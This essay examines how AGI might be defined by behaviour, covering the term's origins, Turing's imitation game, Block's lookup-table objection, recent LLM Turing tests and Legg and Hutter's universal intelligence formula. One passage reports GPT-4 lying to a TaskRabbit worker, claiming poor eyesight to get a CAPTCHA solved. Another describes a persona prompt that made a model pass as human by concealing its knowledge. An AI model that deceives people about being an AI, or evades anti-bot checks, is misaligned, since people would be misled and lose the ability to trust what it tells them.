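# Defining artificial general intelligence by behaviour, and why "all possible inputs" is hard to test

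## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general rather than narrow ability. A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess, even if it beats every human player. An AGI would handle chess, a tax return, a lease and many problems its makers never anticipated. Researchers agree on little beyond this. Some would use the term for any system that can attempt almost any task in words, while others reserve it for one that matches trained experts at nearly all of their work. Most published definitions specify what an AGI can do but not how it works inside.

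### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he warned that automated arms production could set off an uncontrollable arms race. He needed a name for software that could run a war economy without people. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could take over jobs ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle.

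AI researchers did not notice, and the phrase reached them by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build broadly capable machines, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he found this title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives, and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". He had told the same story in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, adding that narrow AI is real AI too. Peter Voss, who contributed to the book, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. The book came out at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

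The editors could have used "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for much the same idea. Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. Its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly disparaging label for a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind, which John Searle had stated in order to attack it.

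Goertzel was not happy with "general" either, because every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. Pennachin and Goertzel point out in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. If "general" meant "without exception", humans would not have general intelligence. The word doesn't specify how wide a range of problems a system must handle, so a usable definition has to set that range somewhere between one domain and everything.

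For some years the term "AGI" was used mainly by a small community that wanted to revive the original ambition of AI, and then companies adopted it. OpenAI's 2018 charter tied it to economically valuable work, and other business definitions depend even less on what the system itself can do. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists one definition that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% growth in world output. Both describe economic outcomes, so a system could have every ability its makers hoped for and still fall short because of regulation or a price war.

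The level of ability people expect of AGI has also risen. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, consciousness or a soul. Musser separates ability from generality, which this usage conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas accordingly dates AGI to when machines acquired language, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it already existed. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar announcement about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither named a definition or a test.

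### Behaviour and mechanism

A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does in response to its inputs, where an input is everything the system receives before it responds, including the whole conversation so far. The best-known example is Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel defend this approach by arguing that intelligence is "about what, not how". They allow that only certain internal structures may be able to produce sufficiently intelligent behaviour. But in their view, research in psychology and computer science was nowhere near identifying those structures, so naming them in a definition would be guesswork.

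In Pennachin and Goertzel's own book, Pei Wang offers a rival definition of intelligence as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. His requirements include that the system must have finite computing power, handle tasks that can arrive at any time with deadlines, and make guesses that go beyond the evidence. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that this definition is "not purely behavioral", and use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as an example. AIXI assumes infinite computing power and could solve any problem at least as well as any finite machine, yet it is not intelligent by Wang's definition. They find that result unintuitive, though it will seem natural to someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to manage with limited resources. The example shows how Wang's definition differs from a purely behavioural one, because even a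 flawless record of answers would not be enough to show that a system is intelligent.

Many definitions of AGI mix claims about behaviour with claims about the machine itself. Gubrud's phrase about "complexity and speed" describes the machine, so a simple, slow design that could run the mine and plan the battle would fail that clause while meeting the purpose he gave for it. Pennachin and Goertzel begin their chapter by describing AGI as software with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", and nine pages later exclude the internals from the definition of intelligence. An outside observer can check the behavioural clauses of such definitions against test results, but has no obvious way to check the rest. Under a behavioural definition, however, anything that produces the right responses qualifies, however unintelligent its mechanism looks, and Ned Block based a famous objection on this.

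### From a description to a test

To operationalise a definition is to turn it into a procedure whose result competent people would agree on, and a behavioural definition can fail to allow this. Pennachin and Goertzel quote one from a treatise on robotics, "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions", which two observers could apply to the same robot with opposite results. They acknowledge that "appropriate" is subjective, and that a creature used to living inside stars might find the Earth as predictable as a chessboard. Their own variant, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, has the same problem with the word "complex". "Beats the world chess champion in a match" is fully operational but too narrow to define AGI. It is hard to get agreement on the result while keeping the definition general.

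Five choices stand between a phrase like these and a certification, meaning a procedure that decides whether a given system meets the definition.

A definition of AGI has to specify what counts as part of the system. A language model produces text, while the harness, the software around it during a test, controls its memory, its tools and how many attempts it gets. The system can also include people. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) retells an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a server and a web browser. The model got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by messaging a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Calderonio treats this as a good example of generality with minimal human help, but the experimenters had suggested that a TaskRabbit worker could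 solve the puzzle and had prompted GPT-4 to reason about the worker's question. The episode shows that GPT-4 and an experimenter could solve the problem together, but not whether GPT-4 alone would have proposed hiring anyone.

A definition of AGI also has to specify the tasks. A task is an input, or a series of inputs, together with a standard of success, so "write a good novel" is incomplete until someone says who judges it. Definitions differ widely in the tasks they cover. In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed testing machines on the jobs people are paid to do, including plumbing and nursing, while METR's definition covers only non-physical work. Calderonio compares five published definitions, three of which refer to achieving goals across many environments. Another, by Andrea Roli and colleagues, requires a system to find and refine its own goals without human intervention, which a list of tasks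 with preset goals cannot test.

The quantifier in a definition sets how many of the tasks a system must do. It can require all of them, most of them, or every item on a fixed list, or it can use a weighted average. A definition that requires all tasks from an unlimited pool is a universal definition, which covers every possible input or task of some kind. A weighted average needs a task distribution, which is a rule for how likely each task is to appear in a test or how much it counts. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, and that fraction depends on whether an occupation with a million workers counts once or a million times.

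The comparison standard is the performance a system must match, and the last choice is what resources it may use. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing expected his planned computer to do any job of a human computer, meaning a clerk who calculates, in one ten-thousandth of the time. The amount of hardware can matter as much as speed. Pennachin and Goertzel imagine an IQ test for computers on which one program scores 500 using 5,000 machines and another scores 100 using one. In their terms, the first has more intelligence and the second more "efficient intelligence". Musser reports that Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data present systems need, rather than naming a task that they fail. Bach complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.

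*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an annotated list of proposals from 1947 to 2025, shows that few definitions settle all five. The table compares three entries from the list with Gubrud's and METR's definitions. The three are by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom; by Katja Grace and colleagues, who survey AI researchers; and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

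| Definition | Tasks | Quantifier | Comparison standard | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | industrial and military operations | essentially any phase | the human brain | open |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | human professions | most | a typical human | open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | tasks in general | every | human workers | no human help; cheaper than the workers |
| Amodei's "powerful AI", 2024 | fields such as biology, programming and mathematics | most relevant fields | a Nobel Prize winner | the tools of a person who works remotely |
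| METR, undated | non-physical work, including months-long projects | the vast majority | an expert | open |

### Whose level is "human level"?

Every row of the table mentions people, but few rows mention the same people. Müller and Bostrom deliberately avoided the phrase "human-level" in their survey of expert opinion, and defined the machine's ability as carrying out professions "at least as well as a typical human". This still leaves unclear which people set the standard, because a typical human cannot carry out most professions at all. Taken literally, the definition requires a machine to perform surgery only as well as someone with no surgical training, so a machine could meet that standard and still be useless in a hospital. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, which is a far higher standard, but their wording does not say so.

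An average person, a skilled professional and the best specialist are different standards, and the gaps between them vary by task. All three may recognise a friend's face about equally well, but the average person scores about zero at proving theorems. Raising the standard therefore makes some tasks harder to pass by more than others, which changes which tasks determine whether a system meets it.

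The highest standard can exclude every human. If ten specialists are each the best in the world at a different one of ten tasks, none of them meets a definition that requires matching the best specialist at all ten. Amodei's comparison has a similar consequence. A Nobel laureate in chemistry is usually not a great programmer, so a system that outdoes prizewinners in most fields would be well beyond any actual prizewinner. People may have good reasons to care about such a system, but "human-level" is an odd name for it. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

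### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a system passes nine of the ten tasks in a test, and the system, the comparison standard and the resources are all settled. The system fails if the definition requires all tasks but passes if it requires only most of them.

A weighted average gives each task a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system's score is the total weight of the tasks it passes. If the system passes nine of ten equally weighted tasks, each task has a weight of 0.1 and the score is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, or 90%. If the failed task instead has a weight of 0.4, the other nine share the remaining 0.6 and the system scores 60%.

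The heavier weight can be reasonable. The nine tasks might be written examinations, and the tenth a three-month job that has to be learned along the way. If tasks were drawn at random from what people actually do at work, 40% of them might be of the tenth kind, and the expected success rate would then be 60%. With a single failure, the score always equals 1 minus the weight of the failed task, so whoever sets the weights can give the same results any score between 0 and 100%. Someone also has to choose the pass mark. A pass mark of 75% would make the system an AGI if the tasks are weighted equally, but not if the tenth task counts for 40%.

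All of these rules are at least easy to apply to ten tasks, but not to an endless pool. One failure would then disprove the claim that a system can do "all" tasks, and no finite number of passes could prove it. "Most" is undefined until someone specifies how to count. A task distribution makes sampling possible, but people can dispute whose distribution to use. A fixed list settles that dispute but gives developers a target to build for, which may leave a system good at the listed tasks and little else. The two things to find out about each definition, from Turing's game to the standards that people have applied to GPT-6 Astra, are therefore which of its choices makes it testable and what is lost by making it.

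## Turing's imitation game and Block's lookup table

Alan Turing's imitation game leaves the choice of tasks to a human interrogator, who can ask about anything that fits into a typed message. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He thought answering it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

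### The game and the prediction

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine is therefore compared with a man pretending to be a woman. If men fool interrogators in 30% of games, a machine has to fool them in about 30% too. Later in the paper, a man takes over the woman's part, and Turing does not explain the change.

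Turing argued that typed questions can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" while leaving out beauty and running speed, which he considered irrelevant. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and the answer to a chess problem. The imagined player declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721, an error a person might make.

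Turing treated playing the imitation game well as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so lose the game. He called this objection "a very strong one", but saw no need to worry about it if some machine did play well.

Turing also forecast in the paper that in about fifty years, computers with about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of this forecast, not Turing's criterion, which has no time limit.

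### From a game to a capacity

In any actual game, the interrogator asks only a few questions. People who take a win as a sign of intelligence assume that the machine would also have coped with the questions another interrogator would have asked. Ned Block turned this assumption into an explicit definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He aimed to repair the Turing test until the usual objections no longer applied, and then to describe a machine that passes the repaired test without being intelligent. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being smarter than other people.

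If intelligence were defined as passing the test, a machine that passed by luck would count as intelligent. Block therefore changes the definition to a disposition to pass. Judges are also unreliable. A sharp judge might unmask an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style, and a gullible one might accept ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. When someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA could pick out "father" and ask what else came to mind about him. To avoid relying on judges, Block assumes for the sake of argument that someone has defined a "sensible" reply.

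Block finally replaces "disposition" with "capacity" in the definition, because a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, has the capacity to answer intelligently but isn't disposed to. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is now the capacity to respond sensibly to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". That last phrase makes the definition universal, since it covers even conversations that nobody will ever hold.

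### A machine that stores every conversation

People can type only finitely many different series of sentences in an hour, because they can type only so many letters in that time. In some of these series, every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. Block imagines a large, clever team with a very large grant listing all the series of this kind. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes them in the voice of one definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

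The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations in its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers can store less by using a tree, with one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible next remark, and so on. Either way, the machine only looks up what its programmers wrote, and a longer test requires only a longer table.

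If the programmers have done their job, no series of questions within the hour will get a foolish answer, so the machine has the capacity that the repaired definition requires. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

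Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He allows that a machine could be intelligent without working like a human brain, as could Martians with a very different psychology, and he rules out only processing as poor as a search through a list. He also holds that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own and not just a display of its makers' intelligence, in the same way that people's thoughts are their own although their parents raised them.

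### Counting the conversations

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80 different 20-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but an interrogator is free to type gibberish, so a definition that covers every input has to cover it too.

Block reaches a smaller figure by counting only sentences that make sense. The psychologist George Miller and his co-authors had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree version needs far less storage because it holds only one reply to each remark, but if the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, it still needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies. Block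 also suggests restricting the test to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, which would cut the number of 20-word messages from 10^80 to about 4 × 10^58.

These numbers rule out exhaustive testing as well. To check that a system replies sensibly to every input, a tester would have to try every entry in Block's table. At a million inputs a second, 10^15 opening remarks would take about 32 years. But an input includes the whole conversation so far, so if 10^15 second remarks could follow each opening, there would be 10^30 cases. Testing those would take 10^24 seconds, about two million times the age of the universe, and someone would also have to judge the replies. If the system passed, the complete record of the test would be a table of the kind Block describes. Testers can only sample the inputs, and how much the results prove depends on how they choose the sample.

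### Does the size of the table matter?

One objection to Block is that nobody could ever build such a machine. He accepts that 10^1500 is greater than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, pointing this out would refute it, even if the critic had no better definition. Likewise, one unintelligent machine with the required capacity, even an imaginary one, refutes the claim that the capacity amounts to intelligence. Block also speculates that matter may be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. This is the least persuasive part of his answer, and his argument does not need it.

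The lookup table's physical impossibility does matter to people who treat conversation as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion (4 × 10^11) parameters, the numbers set during training. That is far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10^80 messages. If such a model gives sensible answers to a wide range of new questions, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This does not settle what it is doing, or whether that deserves to be called thinking. Block also cautions that ordinary people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to match them might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's.

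Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the argument in 1978, wanted to amend the definition so that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on the machine's internal processing. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, some variant of his lookup table might postpone it long enough to pass a reasonable test. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, because human thinking may also rely on methods that work only for short problems.

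A behaviourist who adds a simple limit on size or speed is less open to the charge of having given in. An observer can measure a machine and time its answers without knowing how it works, and a definition has to cover resources anyway. A rule that the machine must fit in a room and reply within a minute would exclude Block's lookup table, but only because the table happens to be too big. If new physics made it possible to fit the table into the room, it would qualify, and anyone who shares Block's view would still deny that it thinks. A limit on resources can make a pass better evidence of intelligence, but it leaves Block's point about the concept of intelligence unanswered.

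A test of random or unlimited length would also defeat a table written for a one-hour conversation. Block replies that no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years, so intelligence can't require the capacity to go on for ever. A defender of the behavioural definition can say that people would go on for ever if death, boredom and limited memory did not interfere. Block concedes that this may be true, but notes that it separates a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, and so again describes the system's internal workings.

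*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a peer-reviewed response to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but blames its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. It is hard to say which behaviour shows this, since Block stipulates that every typed reply is sensible. Testing more than typed replies does not obviously help, because Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different signals in a given time, in which case programmers could in principle write a table for a whole robot.

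How much this matters to a definition of AGI depends on what the definition is for. An employer who needs leases drafted has no reason to prefer a thinking machine to a table that produces the same drafts, so Pennachin and Goertzel's view that intelligence is a matter of "what, not how" suits that employer. Someone who wants to know whether the machine understands the leases also has to consider how the machine drafts them, because Block's example suggests that a table could produce the same drafts without understanding them.

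### Right answers and general methods

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies Block's argument to current AI tests. "Intelligence is not behavior," he writes, and he holds that a theory of intelligence has to describe the structures and processes that connect inputs to outputs. His main argument is that inferring general intelligence from correct answers commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A system with general intelligence would answer the questions correctly, but so might a system without it, just as a test-taker could get a perfect score by memorising the answer key.

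One of Roitblat's examples is a type of question meant to test common sense. City councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to say who "they" are. He points out that a model might get this right because "feared" has a stronger statistical association with councillors than with demonstrators.

Roitblat is right that the score alone cannot rule out a shortcut based on word associations. However, a tester can detect such a shortcut by writing new sentences in which the associations point to the wrong answer. Block's table would get these sentences right too. Roitblat's examples therefore show the need for more varied tests, and only Block's example supports the stronger claim that no amount of behaviour would be enough. Scientists also routinely infer causes from effects by ruling out rival explanations. Roitblat calls for experiments to find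 out whether a model's competence is general, and these would presumably mostly involve observing what the model does.

### Turing tests with language models

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of 8 messages over 4.2 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each played with two prompts. One contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and the other added a persona. The baselines were ELIZA and OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

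The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if the rate at which interrogators chose it as the human was not significantly below 50%, the result of random guessing. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people it played against. They chose ELIZA at a low rate, which shows that they were not guessing throughout. Without the persona, neither model passed among the students.

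Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, which is easier to meet than a 50% threshold. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 without a persona, which meets the forecast, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points. Turing's own criterion depends on how often a man can pass as a woman, not on a fixed 50%, and Jones and Bergen did not run that comparison.

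The persona was a 19-year-old introvert who liked video games, used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They call the choice between crediting the model and crediting the prompt's writers "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train the same manner into a model. Their argument is reasonable for judging the finished system, but less convincing as a claim about GPT-4.5's own ability, because people had already worked out which persona would fool other people.

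*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of dialogues from the experiment to test language models as judges, so it is not an independent replication. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran new three-party games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. To reduce their own influence, they had the model write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

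That counts as a pass under the preregistered criterion, but 36 games are too few to show that judges could not tell the difference. Excluding undecided cases, the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 68%. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, yet the median judge asked only five questions, partly because each participant was also answering someone else's. Judges who relied on language did worst, since they often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Results of this kind also depend on what the judges know to ask. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

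Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder by having the machine imitate one particular person to that person's own friends and colleagues. Interrogators picked the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. In 7 of 10 rounds, they picked the machine over a friend attempting the same imitation. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The researchers also set a discussion topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to prevent interrogators from asking questions such as what birthday present they had last given the person. Friends would normally ask such questions to catch an impostor, so the rules excluded some of the most revealing inputs.

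### Eight messages and an open-ended capacity

The 2025 result is good evidence that GPT-4.5, with the right prompt, could pass for a stranger in a short chat with an untrained interrogator. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how well a machine can stand in for a person, and that it tests humanlikeness directly and intelligence only indirectly. Block defines a capacity that covers every conversation, and an exchange of eight messages is a tiny sample of those.

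The sample was also far from random. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) similarly criticises the classical test for covering "only a narrow slice" of natural conversation.

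Longer conversations might make machines easier to identify, but there is little evidence either way. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that length had no significant overall effect on how well people recognised human conversations, but its participants compared group discussions and could not question anyone. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. Some forecasting questions about AGI specify an adversarial Turing test.

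Even a perfect record under those conditions would not show competence, because a reply can be sensible without being competent. The successful persona prompt included an instruction to have no "expansive world knowledge", and interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. A model can therefore do well by hiding knowledge or lacking it. Turing's imagined player answered sensibly when it declined to write the sonnet. A system could respond that sensibly to every possible message, and so meet Block's definition, without being able to write a poem, draft a lease or prove a theorem.

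## Legg and Hutter's score over all computable environments

A definition based on achieving goals, rather than giving sensible replies, would distinguish a system that can draft a lease from one that declines to. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed well-known experts' definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula that gives a single number to any agent, whether a person, a fly or a program. They defined the "wide range" as every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

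### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent player will eventually notice if the coins are biased and change the guess.

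Legg and Hutter's test uses rewards instead of instructions because it is meant for every kind of agent, including those that don't understand language. People train dogs the same way, with treats for the right behaviour. Chess fits the framework if winning brings a reward, and so does writing a novel if someone scores the result. An environment therefore includes both a task's inputs and its standard of success.

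Legg and Hutter include only environments whose responses, or the probabilities of those responses, can be calculated by a program, so coin tosses are allowed. They see no evidence that anything in physics breaks this rule. They also cap the total reward in any environment at 1, which keeps the sums finite.

### The formula

The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule that determines how it acts after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions. μ (mu) is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which determines its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of its expected rewards over all computable environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight.

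K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

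A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing will succeed in it.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no patterns. Deep Blue also scores low because, although it plays chess superbly, it can do nothing else. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^−1000 to the score, or about 10^−301. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. It still fails when the environment rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it does not remember its own last action. A learner with a longer memory does better,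 and one that also plans ahead does better still. AIXI, which weighs every computable environment and every possible future, has the highest score of all.

### Why simple environments count for more

Suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. After 1 and 1, one learner predicts 1 and another predicts 0. Two sequences begin this way, 111 and 110, and each learner gets one of them right. The same is true for the other three openings, so every prediction rule is right on four of the eight possible sequences.

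The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. David Wolpert proved them for learning in the 1990s, and he and William Macready proved them for search. Every learner does equally well on unseen cases when its results are averaged uniformly over all possible problems, because for each problem where a habit helps, there is another where it hurts. Learners' averages can differ when the problems have unequal weights. If 111 counts three times as much as 110, the learner that expects repetition scores three times as much as the other learner on this pair.

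Legg and Hutter's more basic reason for using unequal weights is that there are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent.

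The no-free-lunch theorems show that a useful average has to favour some problems, but they don't show that it should favour simple ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who shares that doubt can read the score as measuring how well an agent would do if simple environments were more likely.

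The weights also fall steeply as complexity increases. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Why nobody can compute the score

To find K(μ), a researcher has to show that no program shorter than the one they have specifies the same environment. They can't do this by running all the shorter programs, because some may run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the incomputability of the score to this result, known as the halting problem. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but has no general way to rule out a 400-bit program. The sum also has infinitely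 many terms, so even someone with a table of all the complexities could not finish the calculation.

Legg and Hutter accept this, and defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run many statistical tests instead. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter likewise prefer to define intelligence in full and then improve the tests. The comparison is also a good argument against defining AGI by a fixed list of tasks.

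### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, observe that environments based on lists would have short programs in Lisp, while those based on logical rules would have short programs in Prolog. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, to determine the lengths.

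Suppose environment A has a complexity of 2 and environment B has a complexity of 5 on reference machine U, and these values are swapped on reference machine V. On U, A has a weight of 2^−2 = 0.25 and B has a weight of 2^−5, or about 0.031. On V, the weights are swapped too. The table shows the scores of three agents if these are the only two environments.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on U | Score on V |
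|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 | 0.169 |

The two specialists swap places when the machine changes, although neither behaves differently. The all-rounder comes second on both machines, but if it earned 0.9 in each environment, it would score about 0.253 and come first on both. Legg and Hutter similarly expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments.

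They also had a mathematical reason for optimism. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translating program, so changing machines alters complexity by at most the translator's length. A difference of 100 bits is trivial for a string a billion bits long. But complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference of 100 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^100, or about 10^30.

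Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the score. For any version of AIXI, they describe an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

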